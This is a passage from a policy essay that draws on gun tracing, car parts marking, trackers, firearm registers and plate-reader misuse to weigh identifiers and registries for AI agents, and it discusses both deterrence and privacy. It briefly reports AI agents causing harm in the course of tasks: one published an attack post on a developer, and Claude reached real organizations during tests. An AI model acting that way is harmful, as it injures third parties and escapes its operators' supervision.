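The chance of being caught and penalized is smaller than the share of acts that investigators could trace, because a victim must also notice and report the act, and someone must then impose a penalty. In the invented example for the four conditions of a trace, investigators could trace about 32 percent of acts. Suppose victims notice half of the acts and report half of those, and one in five of the people traced is penalized. The chance of being caught and penalized is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.324 × 0.2, or about 1.6 percent.

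| Chance of being caught and penalized | Penalty needed to outweigh a $1,000 gain |
| --- | --- |
| 100 percent | $1,000 |
| 32 percent | $3,100 |
| 10 percent | $10,000 |
| 1.6 percent | $62,000 |
| 0.1 percent | $1,000,000 |

A mark that nobody could remove or misread would raise the share of traceable acts to 40 percent and lower the penalty needed to deter misuse from $62,000 to $50,000. Helping victims notice every act, without improving the mark, would lower the penalty to $31,000, so better website logs might deter more misuse than better cryptography.

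Very large penalties can be hard to enforce. A person with $5,000 in savings can't pay $62,000, and a court in one country may have no power over a user in another. People also respond less to severity than the formula implies. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment.

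Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught, so officials can try to increase it by telling people that they are on a register, without improving the register itself.

### A letter to gun buyers

In 2007, officials in Los Angeles tried to deter misuse by telling some gun buyers that their purchases were on record. California already kept a permanent record of gun sales and made buyers wait ten days between paying for a gun and collecting it. During the wait, these buyers received a letter signed by the chief of police and by the city and state attorneys' offices. It also told them that they had to file a form if they passed the gun to anyone else. According to CrimeSolutions, the letter warned that if someone used the gun in a crime, the city would prosecute a previous owner who had not filed the form.

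The letter was aimed mainly at straw purchasers. Greg Ridgeway, Anthony Braga, George Tita and Glenn Pierce tested it in two police districts, Devonshire and 77th Street, where residents had bought many guns that police later recovered from other people. Buyers who started a purchase on an odd-numbered day got the letter, and those who started on an even-numbered day formed the comparison group. Few people choose when to buy a gun by whether the date is odd or even, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. The letter went to 878 buyers, while the comparison group had 1,242, probably because the program lapsed between May and August 2007, when nobody got a letter.

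| Outcome | Letter | No letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guns reported stolen, per 1,000 gun-years | 18 | 7 |
| Share of guns reported stolen during the study | 1.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Guns that police recovered as crime guns, per 1,000 guns | 17 | 16 |
| Legally recorded transfers | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

A gun-year is one gun owned for one year. The gap is wider per gun-year than in the simple shares because the researchers followed the comparison group for longer on average.

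The letter had no visible effect on whether buyers recorded transfers, which was its main request. It also did not keep guns out of crime. But recipients were about two and a half times as likely to report a gun stolen (p = 0.01).

The theft reports have two possible explanations, with opposite implications. Thieves couldn't have known who had received a letter, so the letter presumably changed what owners reported and not how many guns thieves took. Honest owners who would not have bothered to report a burglary may have done so because they realized that police could connect the gun to them. That would be useful, since police would learn early that the gun was in the wrong hands. Or buyers who had sold their guns illegally may have reported them stolen to protect themselves, in which case the letter prompted straw purchasers to prepare an excuse. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation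 was right, and both may be.

Detectives could learn more by looking at what happened to the guns. If police find a "stolen" pistol a month later with the buyer's cousin, the report looks false. A third theft report in two years would also justify investigating the buyer. The Los Angeles data include only about 17 theft reports from recipients and 12 from the others (calculated from the shares in the table), which is hardly enough for such an analysis.

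The result for crime guns is also weaker than it looks, because the rates of 17 and 16 per 1,000 represent only about 15 and 20 guns. With so few guns, the researchers could not rule out that the letter had cut the rate by two-fifths or doubled it. They would have needed about 13,500 buyers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of a quarter. They also followed buyers for only 6 to 23 months, which was too short to catch many of the guns that will eventually turn up in crimes. The median gun traced in 2017 had last been sold by a dealer 4.2 years earlier.

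Two reviewers have nevertheless rated this experiment very differently. CrimeSolutions calls the program "Promising," based on the increase in theft reports. *Individuals*, a review by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP) at George Mason University, rates it "No evidence of an effect," based on legal transfers and crime guns, and leaves the theft reports out of its list of key findings. The reviewers agree about the facts but measure success differently. CEBCP's choice is better for judging deterrence, because a theft report may come from someone who committed the offense that the letter was meant to prevent.

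A larger test could have settled the matter, but the researchers couldn't get the data they needed. Los Angeles sent letters to all handgun buyers in the city from January 2013 to September 2015, and the research organization RAND set out to evaluate the program and to follow the guns from the original experiment for longer. RAND's *Disrupting Gun Transfers* (2018) reports that the researchers spent 18 months asking California's justice department for records of individual guns, even though they had been assured beforehand that they would get them. They then spent two more years trying to get the data from ATF.

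That left the researchers with crime totals for the whole city. Gun robberies fell at about the time the letters began, but something else could have caused the drop. They tried to build a comparison from other large US cities but couldn't find a combination whose earlier gun crime resembled that of Los Angeles. They drew no conclusion, and the city ended the program for lack of evidence.

The letters cost between $1.13 and $1.85 each. The whole program would have cost around $61,000 a year, based on about 125 handgun purchases a day and a typical price of $1.33 per letter. RAND pointed out that even an effect too small to measure could justify that cost.

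Warnings may work better when people are closely monitored. Aboaba and Chalfin (2024), in *Can Gun Violence be Deterred at Low Cost?*, report a randomized experiment in New York City with people on parole who had a violent felony conviction or a firearm arrest. At group meetings, officials told them the penalty they would face if they offended again and offered them help from community services. Gun violence didn't fall, but parole violations fell by 15 percent. Parole officers check for violations regularly, so the threat may have been more believable for parole violations, though the offer of help could also explain the drop.

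A company that deploys AI agents could cheaply repeat the Los Angeles experiment by telling a random half of its new customers that their agents' actions are on record and giving the other half only the usual terms of service. With 100,000 new customers, it would have far more statistical power than the Los Angeles researchers did, and it would already hold the data. It should count confirmed misuse separately from reports of stolen accounts, because warned customers might falsely report a theft as an excuse, as some gun buyers may have done. Unlike the police, the company could check many of these reports against its own login records.

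### Marked car parts

The letter changed what people knew about an existing record. Researchers have also tried to measure whether thieves respond to new marks. Starting with the 1987 model year, US car makers put the VIN on the engine, the transmission and 12 major body parts of high-theft car lines. The marks were aimed at chop shops, which take stolen cars apart and sell the pieces. A fender with a number on it is riskier to sell, so a chop shop should pay the thief less for the car. In the formula, marking lowers the gain as well as raising the chance of being caught.

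NHTSA's *Auto Theft and Recovery* (1998), a report to Congress, compared theft rates before and after the change. New cars with marked parts had theft rates up to 20 percent lower than the agency expected. The difference shrank as the cars aged and had apparently vanished by the time they were two. NHTSA thought this fit the view that many professional thieves had learned to obliterate the marks.

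The 20 percent figure has several weaknesses. Only car lines with high theft rates got marks, and a line whose theft rate has been unusually high for a few years tends to move back toward the average anyway. Cars without marks had higher theft rates than expected in the same period. This could be because lines with unusually low theft rates also moved back toward the average, or because thieves switched from marked to unmarked cars. NHTSA concluded that these biases made it essentially impossible to attribute a specific reduction to the marks.

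The size of the effect is also hard to believe. NHTSA thought marking could deter professional thieves but not joyriders, and it put professionals' share of all thefts at 23 percent or more. If the share was 23 percent for these cars, a 20 percent fall in thefts would mean marking had stopped 87 percent of professional thefts. The professionals' share was probably higher for the car lines thieves targeted most, but it would have to be much higher to make a 20 percent fall plausible.

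Other evidence fits the chop shop theory better. After 1987, police recovered fewer stolen cars that were missing an engine, transmission or major body part, and the drop was especially large in car lines with marked parts. In 1996, almost half of the auto theft investigators surveyed thought marks made professional thieves more cautious or put them off completely. All of them thought marks had no effect on amateurs.

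Rhodes and Kling (2003) had more years of data and produced firmer estimates in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Automobile Parts Marking and Anti-Theft Devices*. They compared theft rates by state, year and model, using car models that never had marks or factory antitheft devices to allow for general trends. One method suggested that marking prevented 138 to 207 thefts a year per 100,000 registered cars, and another suggested 220 to 300. An earlier study by the same research company, Abt Associates, had estimated 33 to 158, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

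Marking is so cheap that it probably pays for itself anyway. Rhodes and Kling valued each prevented theft at $6,000 and put the cost of marking at $0.50 to $2.50 per car per year. At the lower cost, marking 100,000 cars costs $50,000 a year and pays for itself if it prevents nine thefts a year. At the higher cost, it must prevent 42, which is more than the earlier study's lowest estimate. Rhodes and Kling also found evidence that thieves didn't switch to less protected cars often enough to cancel out the reduction, but they did not examine whether thieves turned to other crimes.

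An identifier for agents might have a similarly modest effect at a similarly low price. But the effect faded on two-year-old cars, and it could fade faster for agents. A thief has to grind the marks off 14 parts of each car, while someone who works out how to strip an agent's identifier can share the method as a program, and the deterrent effect could then disappear within days.

### Locks and hidden trackers

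Devices that make a car harder to steal have worked better than marks. They lock the car automatically, disable the engine if someone tries to start it without the right key, or sound an alarm, but they don't identify anyone. NHTSA found that thefts fell by 70 percent, immediately and lastingly, after one domestic manufacturer fitted its system as standard equipment between 1989 and 1994. Thefts in which the car was never found fell by 58 percent. Some other manufacturers' devices seemed to work as well, while others made little difference.

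Rhodes and Kling estimated that antitheft devices prevented between 311 and 475 thefts a year per 100,000 cars, more than marking did. But at their assumed cost of $20 per car per year, the devices had to prevent about 330 thefts per 100,000 cars to pay for themselves, and the lowest estimate is below that. A regulator with a fixed budget might get more from marking, while an owner who only wants to keep the car would do better with the device.

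The law has partly treated parts marking and antitheft devices as interchangeable. According to *Major Legislations and Rulemaking Actions*, carmakers have been able since 1987 to ask NHTSA to exempt a car line from marking if they install an antitheft device that the agency judges likely to be as effective. Rhodes and Kling objected that only marked parts help police prove that a fender in a workshop came from a stolen car.

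A limit on what an AI agent can do is the nearest equivalent to an engine immobilizer. If Maria's agent can spend only $200, a criminal who hijacks it can't spend $2,000, even if no one learns the criminal's name. When Claude reached real organizations in tests, a properly closed network would have prevented the harm, while an identifier would have helped only afterwards. Limits also work against people who have nothing to fear from a court. However, an agent that can do less harm can often do less useful work too.

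A hidden tracker has features of both a mark and a lock. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police can follow once the owner reports a theft. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so it doesn't protect that car from being stolen. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt compared US cities before and after the device went on sale. They found that car theft fell sharply in central cities and less elsewhere in the same states, while other crime did not change much.

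Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a tracker, so every car became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt estimated that one more LoJack tracker in a high-crime area brought society a benefit of about 15 times its cost, but that the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit. Most drivers therefore had too little reason to buy one.

LoJack's success supports the idea that criminals respond to traceability, but a tracker can lead police to the thief or the chop shop while the car is still there, whereas a serial number on a fender only identifies whose car it came from. The tracker therefore avoids the weakest step in most traces, which is getting from the person on record to the person who committed the crime.

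Website owners can already set a comparable trap by leaving a false password or access key among their files and arranging for an alert if anybody uses it. An intruding agent can't easily tell the false ones from the real ones. The alert comes early and may show which network the intruder is using, even if the agent carries no identifier. If enough companies did this, intruders would have to be more careful even at companies that had set no traps.

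### Gun dealers with a name to lose

Publicity about a gun shop's record can hurt it because the shop has an address, a license and customers, whereas a thief can abandon one car for another. In 1999 a gun shop near Milwaukee attracted publicity as the US dealer that had sold the most guns traced to crimes. It soon stopped selling small, cheap handguns, which criminals often used.

Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Maria Bulzacchelli counted the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after a retail sale, before and after the shop changed its sales practices (*Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, 2006). The shop had supplied more than half of these guns before the change. Afterward, the number from all dealers in the city fell by 44 percent. If buyers had gone to other shops instead, that number would have fallen much less.

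Public attention seems to have changed what the shop did, and a change at one shop reduced the supply of new guns to criminals across a city. However, the improvement came because the shop stopped selling a product, which it could have done without trace data. Traces made the problem visible to people outside the trade.

In 2003 Congress restricted the release of trace data, which made it much harder for journalists, researchers and cities to learn which dealers' guns repeatedly turned up in crimes. Webster and colleagues studied the same shop again in *Temporal Association between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns to Criminals in Milwaukee* (2012). The number of its guns that reached criminals within a year of sale roughly tripled after the new law.

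The two results are consistent, since diversion fell when the shop's record was public and rose after such records became secret. But both come from a single shop, which the researchers chose because its record was unusual, and federal law gave dealers other protections in the same period. The secrecy also makes the research hard to repeat elsewhere. In *The Science of Gun Policy*, RAND's review of research on gun laws, Morral, Ramchand and colleagues (2018) urged Congress to consider lifting the limits on using trace data for research.

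### Registers of owners

In 1995 Canada passed a law to register nearly every gun, extending a requirement that already covered handguns to ordinary rifles and shotguns. The government had told Parliament that the program would cost about C$2 million after fees. In 2002 Canada's Auditor General reported that the cost would exceed C$1 billion by 2005. That figure includes licensing gun owners, so critics who attribute all of it to registering rifles and shotguns overstate the cost of registration. Parliament abolished the registry for rifles and shotguns in 2012 and kept the one for handguns.

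Langmann (2020), in *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada*, used data from 1981 to 2016 to compare how firearm deaths and other deaths changed around laws that took effect in 1991, 1994 and 2001. He found no benefit for homicide or for suicide among men overall. Among men aged 45 to 59, gun suicides fell after the first two laws but hangings rose, so the total hardly changed.

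Suicide is a poor test of whether registration deters anyone, because a person who intends to die has no reason to fear a trace. Homicide is a better test, although many killers act in anger or expect police to find them anyway. The laws that Langmann studied also introduced background checks, psychological screening, training and licenses, so the study can't show what registration did by itself. Still, the result makes a large effect on homicide unlikely, and a program this expensive would need one to justify it.

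RAND grades the US evidence on how each gun law affects each outcome. The grades are inconclusive, limited, moderate and supportive, which is the strongest. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reports only inconclusive evidence on laws that require people to report, record or register gun sales.

The evidence for licensing is a little stronger. The 2024 edition found limited evidence that licenses and permits to buy guns may reduce mass shootings (The Trace, 2024). The fifth and last scheduled edition, published in January, covers 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). In it, RAND is more confident that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, but still grades the evidence as "limited" (Napoletano, 2026).

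Rosanna Smart, who helps run RAND's project, told The Trace that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective or not worth trying. That is fair, because few studies meet RAND's standards and states often pass several gun laws together. But supporters can't cite RAND's review as evidence that registration works.

A permit may reduce misuse where a register doesn't, because the buyer has to apply before the purchase and an official can refuse. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) studied 48 US states and found lower firearm homicide rates where buyers needed permits, but not where states only required a background check on every sale. A straw purchaser with a clean record can pass a check at the counter but may be less willing to apply for a permit in person, though the study can't show whether this explains the difference.

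*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a 2024 RAND study led by Terry Schell and Rosanna Smart, reached different results. It estimated the combined effect of many state laws. Firearm homicides were about 19 percent lower under the most restrictive combination, and all of that effect came from rules on how people use and store guns. Rules on buying and owning guns seemed to reduce firearm suicides but not homicides. Because the study grouped these rules together, a permit law could still reduce homicides even if the other purchase rules do not.

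The AI equivalent of a gun permit would be a check on customers before they get access to something dangerous, such as an agent that can make large payments. A deployer could refuse a customer who gives a false name or can't explain what the agent is for. If permit laws do reduce homicides, they may do so partly by refusing some people and partly by discouraging others who would have to identify themselves. An identifier issued automatically to anyone who asks would have neither effect.

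### Who would an agent's identifier deter?

Users are the obvious people to deter, and they differ greatly in what they have to lose. A modest penalty can deter someone with a job, a bank account and a real name on file, or a user who means no harm but doesn't supervise an agent properly. The person behind the agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh said they hadn't read it beforehand. They might have been more careful if GitHub had known their name. But the state-sponsored group that Anthropic blamed for the 2025 espionage campaign has little reason to fear a foreign court, so even a perfect trace is unlikely to deter it.

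Determined users can also switch to unmarked tools, which limits how much identifiers can deter them. Suppose a fraudster can make $1,000 with an agent from a well-known deployer, or $700 with an open-weight model on rented hardware, which takes more work. If identifiers bring an expected penalty of $200, the fraudster keeps using the first agent and makes $800. If the expected penalty rises to $400, the fraudster switches and makes $700. Raising it to $10,000 would have no further effect, so identifiers can cost this fraudster at most $300. They stop the fraud only if the unmarked tool isn't worth using at all.

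Traceability may still deter people who can't set up a model themselves, just as some car thieves didn't switch to unmarked cars. But the parallel is limited, because a thief has to find an unmarked car parked nearby, while anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model. As these models get easier to use, the $300 difference will shrink, and so will the deterrent effect on people planning the most serious misuse.

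Deployers are more like the Milwaukee gun shop. They have assets, business customers and a reputation, and they can't operate anonymously without giving those up. They also run so many agents that they are likely to face a complaint eventually. On the figures used earlier, each harmful act has about an 8 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.324) of being traced, so a user who commits one probably won't be identified. But if a company's agents commit 100 unrelated harmful acts, at least one is almost certain to be traced to the company. The investigator can then ask for the logs of the others.

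Publishing complaint rates would put pressure on deployers, provided the rates were adjusted for company size. But it would also give companies an incentive to make complaints harder to file, which would lower the count without reducing misuse. A company with many complaints could also close and reopen under a new name, as a gun dealer can.

Traceability can deter developers in the same way when they run their own models, but the harm they cause is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google seems to have weighed the profits of breaking into another company's systems against a fine. To reduce such accidents, traceability would have to make developers more careful. Suppose a safety check on a test costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $1 million accident from 10 to 2 percent. The check is worth doing because it reduces expected harm by $80,000.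 If victims can trace only half of accidents to the developer, the check saves the developer an average of $40,000 in compensation, and a company that considered only its own costs would skip it. If victims can trace 90 percent, the check saves $72,000, so the company has a good financial reason to run it.

Companies don't always act on that calculation. Anthropic told its victims what had happened even though the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. Identifiers would matter most for a developer that would prefer to stay quiet, and least for one that only releases open-weight models and runs no agents itself.

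The agent itself has no money or freedom to lose, so a warning that its actions are traceable could influence it only through its training. Even then, the warning might not work if the agent has been told that everything around it is a simulation, as Claude was in Anthropic's tests.

The evidence therefore favors introducing identifiers for companies before individual users, though this conclusion depends more on the firms' incentives than on the two studies of one gun shop. A rule could require deployers to put their own name on every request their agents make and to keep records of their customers, with penalties for deployers that repeatedly ignore complaints. The rule would do little to stop a skilled criminal using a downloaded model. But it would give deployers a reason to turn away customers who abuse their agents, and those customers would have to use something less convenient.

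## What do registers cost in privacy?

If deployers had to keep records of their customers, most of the people on file would have agents that never harm anyone, but the records would still put them at risk. A thief could copy the files, an employee could look up a former partner, or a later government could use the files for a purpose nobody mentioned when the records were collected. Many American gun owners fear this kind of government use, and Congress shaped the rules for gun tracing in response.

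### Searching by gun, not by person

Starting in fiscal year 1979, Congress used ATF's annual budget to bar the agency from spending money on centralizing dealers' records, and it made the ban permanent in 2012. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 also banned any federal registry of guns, gun owners or gun transactions. According to the Congressional Research Service, two of the four provisions now in force mainly limit ATF, and the other two limit the FBI, which runs background checks on buyers.

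ATF holds about 1.3 billion images of records from dealers that have closed. Its staff can search them by serial number but not by name (Parsons 2026, *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*). If detectives suspect a man of buying pistols for a gang, ATF can't use the images to list what he bought. The detectives have to wait for the pistols to turn up and then trace each one back to him.

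Gun Owners of America's *ATF's Illegal Gun Registry 101* (2022) argues that this protection is weak because ATF has only switched off the ability to search by name. ATF says the images can't be searched by name or with text-recognition software. Even if ATF is right, anyone with a copy of the images could run such software on them, so the law is gun owners' main protection. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that ATF was mostly obeying it.

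The Tiahrt Amendment, which Congress adopted in 2003, allows ATF to share trace data only with police and prosecutors for criminal investigations. Clay Higgins, who chaired the May 2026 hearing on the amendment, said that it protects informants, undercover officers and gun dealers. In his remarks, published by the House Oversight Committee, he accused ATF of giving protected data to gun control groups, which used it to map gun shops. ATF also sent protected data to Gun Owners of America by mistake, then obtained a gag order to stop the group from sharing it. Related budget provisions require background check records to be destroyed within 24 hours and stop ATF from making dealers count their stock, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

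### Destroying old sale records

Gun-rights groups worry most about the records of closed dealers, because the government holds them. These records are also hard to do without, because in 2023 they helped complete 303,752 of 654,064 traces, or 46 percent, according to ATF figures that Everytown cites.

In May 2026 ATF proposed to destroy most of these records 20 or 30 years after receiving them, which it had never done before. The proposal would also let dealers still in business discard their own records 20 or 30 years after a sale, whereas a 2022 rule makes them keep everything until they close. Makers and importers would be allowed to discard their records of where they sent each gun. That could stop a trace at its first step, even if the shop that sold the gun still had the buyer's form.

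ATF used its successful traces in fiscal 2024 to estimate how many would fail if records were kept for only a limited time. A 20-year limit would have stopped 49,920 of them (11 percent), because they relied on older records, and a 30-year limit would have stopped 29,377 (6 percent). The longer period would therefore save 20,543 traces a year, although the proposal's text puts the gain at "almost 10,000" and calls the difference marginal.

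Fewer traces would probably be lost in the first few years than ATF estimates. The estimate appears to count the 20 years from the date of sale, but for closed dealers' records the period would start when ATF received them. Suppose a shop sold a rifle in 1998 and closed in 2015. ATF could keep the form until 2035, so a trace in 2030 would still succeed with a 32-year-old form. This matters because nearly all traces that need old records depend on closed dealers. ATF counted 48,319 of those in 2024. The losses would grow later, as dealers threw out old forms they would otherwise have handed over on closing.

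Everytown gives another reason to expect traces to need old records more often. Companies made or imported 55.6 million guns for the US market in the 1990s and 150.6 million between 2012 and 2021. By 2040, many guns from the second period will be more than 20 years old. ATF points out that the share of traces needing old records has been falling, but a boom in new sales lowers that share without making the old records less useful.

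The number of serious cases that would be affected is harder to estimate. Between 2010 and 2021, 16,324 traces failed because dealers had legally destroyed the records, and 1,013 (6 percent) involved a homicide or attempted homicide. At that rate, 49,920 failed traces a year would include about 3,100 such cases, though police might solve many of them without the trace.

ATF put no figure on the savings for dealers, calling the benefit one of "unknown magnitude." Its other reason was to ease concerns that it has a registry or will create one. Everytown replied that ATF shouldn't destroy evidence because of a fear that ATF itself considers unfounded. It suggested that dealers send their old records to ATF instead of discarding them. That would save dealers the storage, but it would give the government even more gun owners' names. Everytown also noted that ATF's schedule with the National Archives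 requires it to keep its scanned records for at least 50 years, so ATF would need a new schedule before destroying them.

Gun Owners of America called the proposal a step in the right direction but inadequate (Bearing Arms, *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start*, 2026). Erich Pratt, of the same group, had told a Senate committee in April that the right retention period was zero years (Pratt (2026), in *Written Testimony*). Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, also considers any compulsory retention period excessive.

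Pratt's best example of what owners fear comes from New York City, where, he testified, officials began registering rifles and shotguns in the mid-1960s and promised never to use the lists to take guns from honest citizens. In 1991 the city banned many of the same guns, and the next year police raided the home of a man who had defied the ban. Pratt also lists genocides that followed gun registration, but he doesn't show that the registers made them possible. The New York case does show that a change in the law can end a promise about how officials will use a register.

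He also quotes ATF's admission that it can't link its traces to prosecutions. That is a fair criticism of a system whose defenders justify its records by their results. But the proof is lacking partly because of the Tiahrt limits, which protect privacy.

The public comment period ended on August 4, and the rule was still a proposal in late September.

### A gun register the government stopped enforcing

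The federal government does keep one register of gun owners, under the National Firearms Act of 1934, which covers machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and a few other weapons. Buyers had to send ATF an application with fingerprints and a photograph and wait for approval. Later transfers also needed approval, so this register should name each weapon's current owner. It lists roughly 6.9 million silencers, according to *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026).

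The law also imposed a $200 tax, which Congress cut to zero in 2025 for everything except machine guns and destructive devices such as grenades. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that, without the tax, the registration rules for the other weapons were invalid. His order covered only the parties to the lawsuit, and it took effect on August 13 after the Justice Department chose not to appeal (White (2026), in *Texas court order kicks in striking federal rules on silencers*).

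On October 9 the department went much further than the order required, saying it would stop enforcing registration of silencers, short-barreled rifles and similar weapons for nearly everyone. Richer (2026), in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*, reports exceptions for about 15 states whose own laws require buyers to go through the federal process. Buyers everywhere must still pass a background check and fill in the usual form at the shop, so ATF can still trace a newly sold short-barreled rifle to its first buyer, but the register may no longer show who has it.

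People who rely on this policy take a risk. ATF warned that enforcement could resume if a court overturned the ruling or the department reversed its position. Unregistered weapons would be contraband, and federal law generally gives owners no way to register them later. Lickenbrock, who writes for an Everytown website, opposes the new policy, but the warning comes from ATF. An AI registry could put users in the same position if one government told them registration was optional and the next penalized those who had believed it.

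### A leak without a hacker

Pratt warned the Senate that a hacker who got into ATF's database could expose more than 100 million gun owners. Nobody is known to have done that, but California accidentally exposed a smaller group. On June 27, 2022, its Department of Justice launched a public website with gun statistics. For about 12 hours, visitors could also download records of some 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits, including their names, home addresses and dates of birth.

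An outside law firm that investigated for the department found that staff had published the records by accident and didn't understand the security settings. Visitors from 507 internet addresses had already downloaded the data, and the department couldn't recall those copies by taking down the website. Some applicants had sought permits because they feared a stalker or had received threats at work, and the leaked data included their home addresses.

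The people running an AI registry would probably want to publish statistics too, such as the number of complaints about each deployer. They could avoid California's mistake by producing the statistics on a separate system that never receives names.

### Drivers' home addresses

For much of the 20th century, US car registers were open to almost anyone. In many states, a person with a plate number could pay the motor vehicle department a small fee for the owner's name and address. This helped people injured by a driver, but also stalkers.

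In 1989 Robert Bardo, an obsessed fan of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, paid a private investigator to find her. The investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. Bardo went to her apartment in Los Angeles and shot her dead at the door. California soon restricted access to its records.

Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994. During the debate, supporters described anti-abortion activists who noted license plates outside clinics and used them to find patients and doctors at home. The Act forbids state motor vehicle departments from releasing personal information in their records except for 14 listed purposes, including police work, court cases, insurance claims and recalls. People can sue for at least $2,500 if someone unlawfully obtains or discloses their information.

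Someone hit by a driver can therefore still find the car's keeper through the police, an insurer or a lawsuit, but a stranger with no legal reason to know can't. British campaigners for number plates wanted victims to be able to do this in 1902. The Act hardly hindered investigators, because police kept their access.

The Act has many exceptions, however. Licensed private investigators may get records if they state a permitted purpose, which a state clerk has little way to verify. The Act also covers only the register, not sightings of the plate. Nobody had much reason to regulate sightings in 1994, when few people could record more than a handful of plates a day.

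### Misuse of plate readers

A network of cameras can turn a plate number into a record of someone's movements without revealing who owns the car. Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 Flock cameras, and one resident learned in a lawsuit against the city that they had recorded his car 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day. A federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026, finding that the cameras didn't follow drivers closely enough to violate the Constitution, though a court might rule differently for a city with more cameras.

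In the most disputed search, in May 2025, an officer searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had ended a pregnancy at home. The sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, was looking for her, and some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The reason the officer entered for the search mentioned the abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that came out months later showed that deputies had also opened an investigation into the death of the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

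Flock requires officers to give a reason for each search, and this officer did. That left a record journalists could find, but it didn't stop the search, because nobody had to approve the reason first. Flock later added filters to block searches that mention abortion in states that restrict such use, but an officer can get around this kind of filter by typing "missing person" as the reason.

Other officers have used the cameras for private ends. In November 2025 Georgia investigators arrested the police chief of Braselton, accusing him of using plate readers to stalk and harass people. In 2026 Milwaukee prosecutors charged an officer, accusing him of looking up the cars of someone he was dating and another person well over 100 times. Search logs can expose such misuse, but only if somebody reads them. Nobody knows how common it is, because an officer who looks up a neighbor once and types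 a plausible reason will rarely attract attention.

Immigration enforcement has caused the widest conflict between cities and Flock. Illinois forbids its police to share plate data for immigration enforcement, but a state audit in August 2025 found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras. Flock said it had been running a limited trial with federal agencies, and paused it. Evanston, a Chicago suburb, ended its contract with Flock. When Flock put cameras back up without permission, the city ordered it to remove them and covered them in the meantime.

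Austin had already let its Flock contract lapse that summer. In February 2026 Mountain View, California, switched off its Flock cameras after its police found that federal and other outside agencies had searched the city's data without approval. The city's policy had prohibited such access, but a setting on Flock's system allowed it. Many other cities kept their cameras and tightened the rules on sharing.

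### One identifier in many databases

An agent's identifier could reveal more than a plate. A camera records where a car was, and someone has to guess why the driver went there. A website's log may contain the user's actual question. The privacy cost depends heavily on whether the agent shows every website the same identifier. Suppose Maria's agent does four things for her in a week:

| Service | What the agent did | Fixed identifier | Pairwise identifiers |
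| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | Booked a flight in Maria's name | 7Q4 | 7Q4 |
| Pharmacy | Checked the price of a pregnancy test | 7Q4 | M2X |
| Search engine | Looked up abortion law in Texas | 7Q4 | 9LD |
| Messaging service | Asked a clinic for an appointment | 7Q4 | T6B |

Only the airline needs to know Maria's name. But with a fixed identifier, a data broker that bought all four logs could match the entries marked "7Q4" and use the airline's record to attach her name to all of them, without hacking anything or asking the registry. If the agent had used the same identifier for three years, the broker could also link her to three years of searches and purchases.

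If an agent used pairwise identifiers, a different one for each party it deals with, the broker would have four strings with nothing visible in common. Agents can do this with almost no effort, whereas a driver can't fit a new plate for every street, so registering agents needn't reduce privacy as much as registering cars does.

The services may still be able to link Maria's records in other ways. If she pays the pharmacy with the card she used for the flight, the card number connects the two purchases. An agent that runs on her home computer also shows each site the same internet address. A hosted agent's address reveals less, because its requests come from servers that may also handle requests for thousands of other users. Pairwise identifiers remove the easiest way to link records but don't make Maria anonymous.

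They also don't limit what a single service learns over time. A search company that sees "9LD" every day for a year will know a great deal about whoever is behind it. The registry could issue a new identifier each month, but that would make it harder for the company to recognize an agent it had banned.

### The registry as a target

Pairwise identifiers protect Maria only while the registry keeps its records secret, because those records connect 7Q4, M2X, 9LD and T6B. A thief who stole them could sell them to anyone who held the services' logs. The registry could issue new identifiers the next day, but the old logs would still contain the old ones. Maria would be in much the same position as the permit applicants in California, who couldn't take back their addresses.

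The registry might also build up a second, more revealing record of which services each agent visits and when. This would happen if every service asked the registry to confirm each identifier. With a million users and 20 checks per user per day (invented numbers), it would collect 7.3 billion entries a year, much like a plate-reader network for the web. The registry could avoid this by giving each agent a signed statement that services can check themselves, the way a website checks a signed request. Services would then contact the registry only to check whether an identifier had been cancelled or to make a complaint. If they downloaded the full list of cancelled identifiers, they wouldn't reveal which one they were checking.

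A government has an easier way in than a thief, since it can demand the records. It might ask the registry for three quite different things:

- the name behind T6B, because the messaging service has reported a threat;
- every identifier that belongs to Maria;
- the names of everyone whose agent contacted the clinic.

US gun law allows the first kind of search in ATF's dealer records and forbids the second. A law on agent registries could do the same, and investigators would lose little, because those who already suspect Maria can ask a court for her deployer's logs. The third kind is the most dangerous to innocent people, since one request could identify thousands of them. It would require the registry to keep a record of visits, which is a good reason not to keep one.

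### The surveillance objection

The strongest argument against agent identifiers is that they could amount to an identity card for using the internet. If agents come to do most of people's reading, shopping and writing, a rule that every agent must be traceable to a person would cover nearly everything those people do online. Supporters may want the records only to fight fraud, but the records would be available for other uses, as they were in New York and Johnson County.

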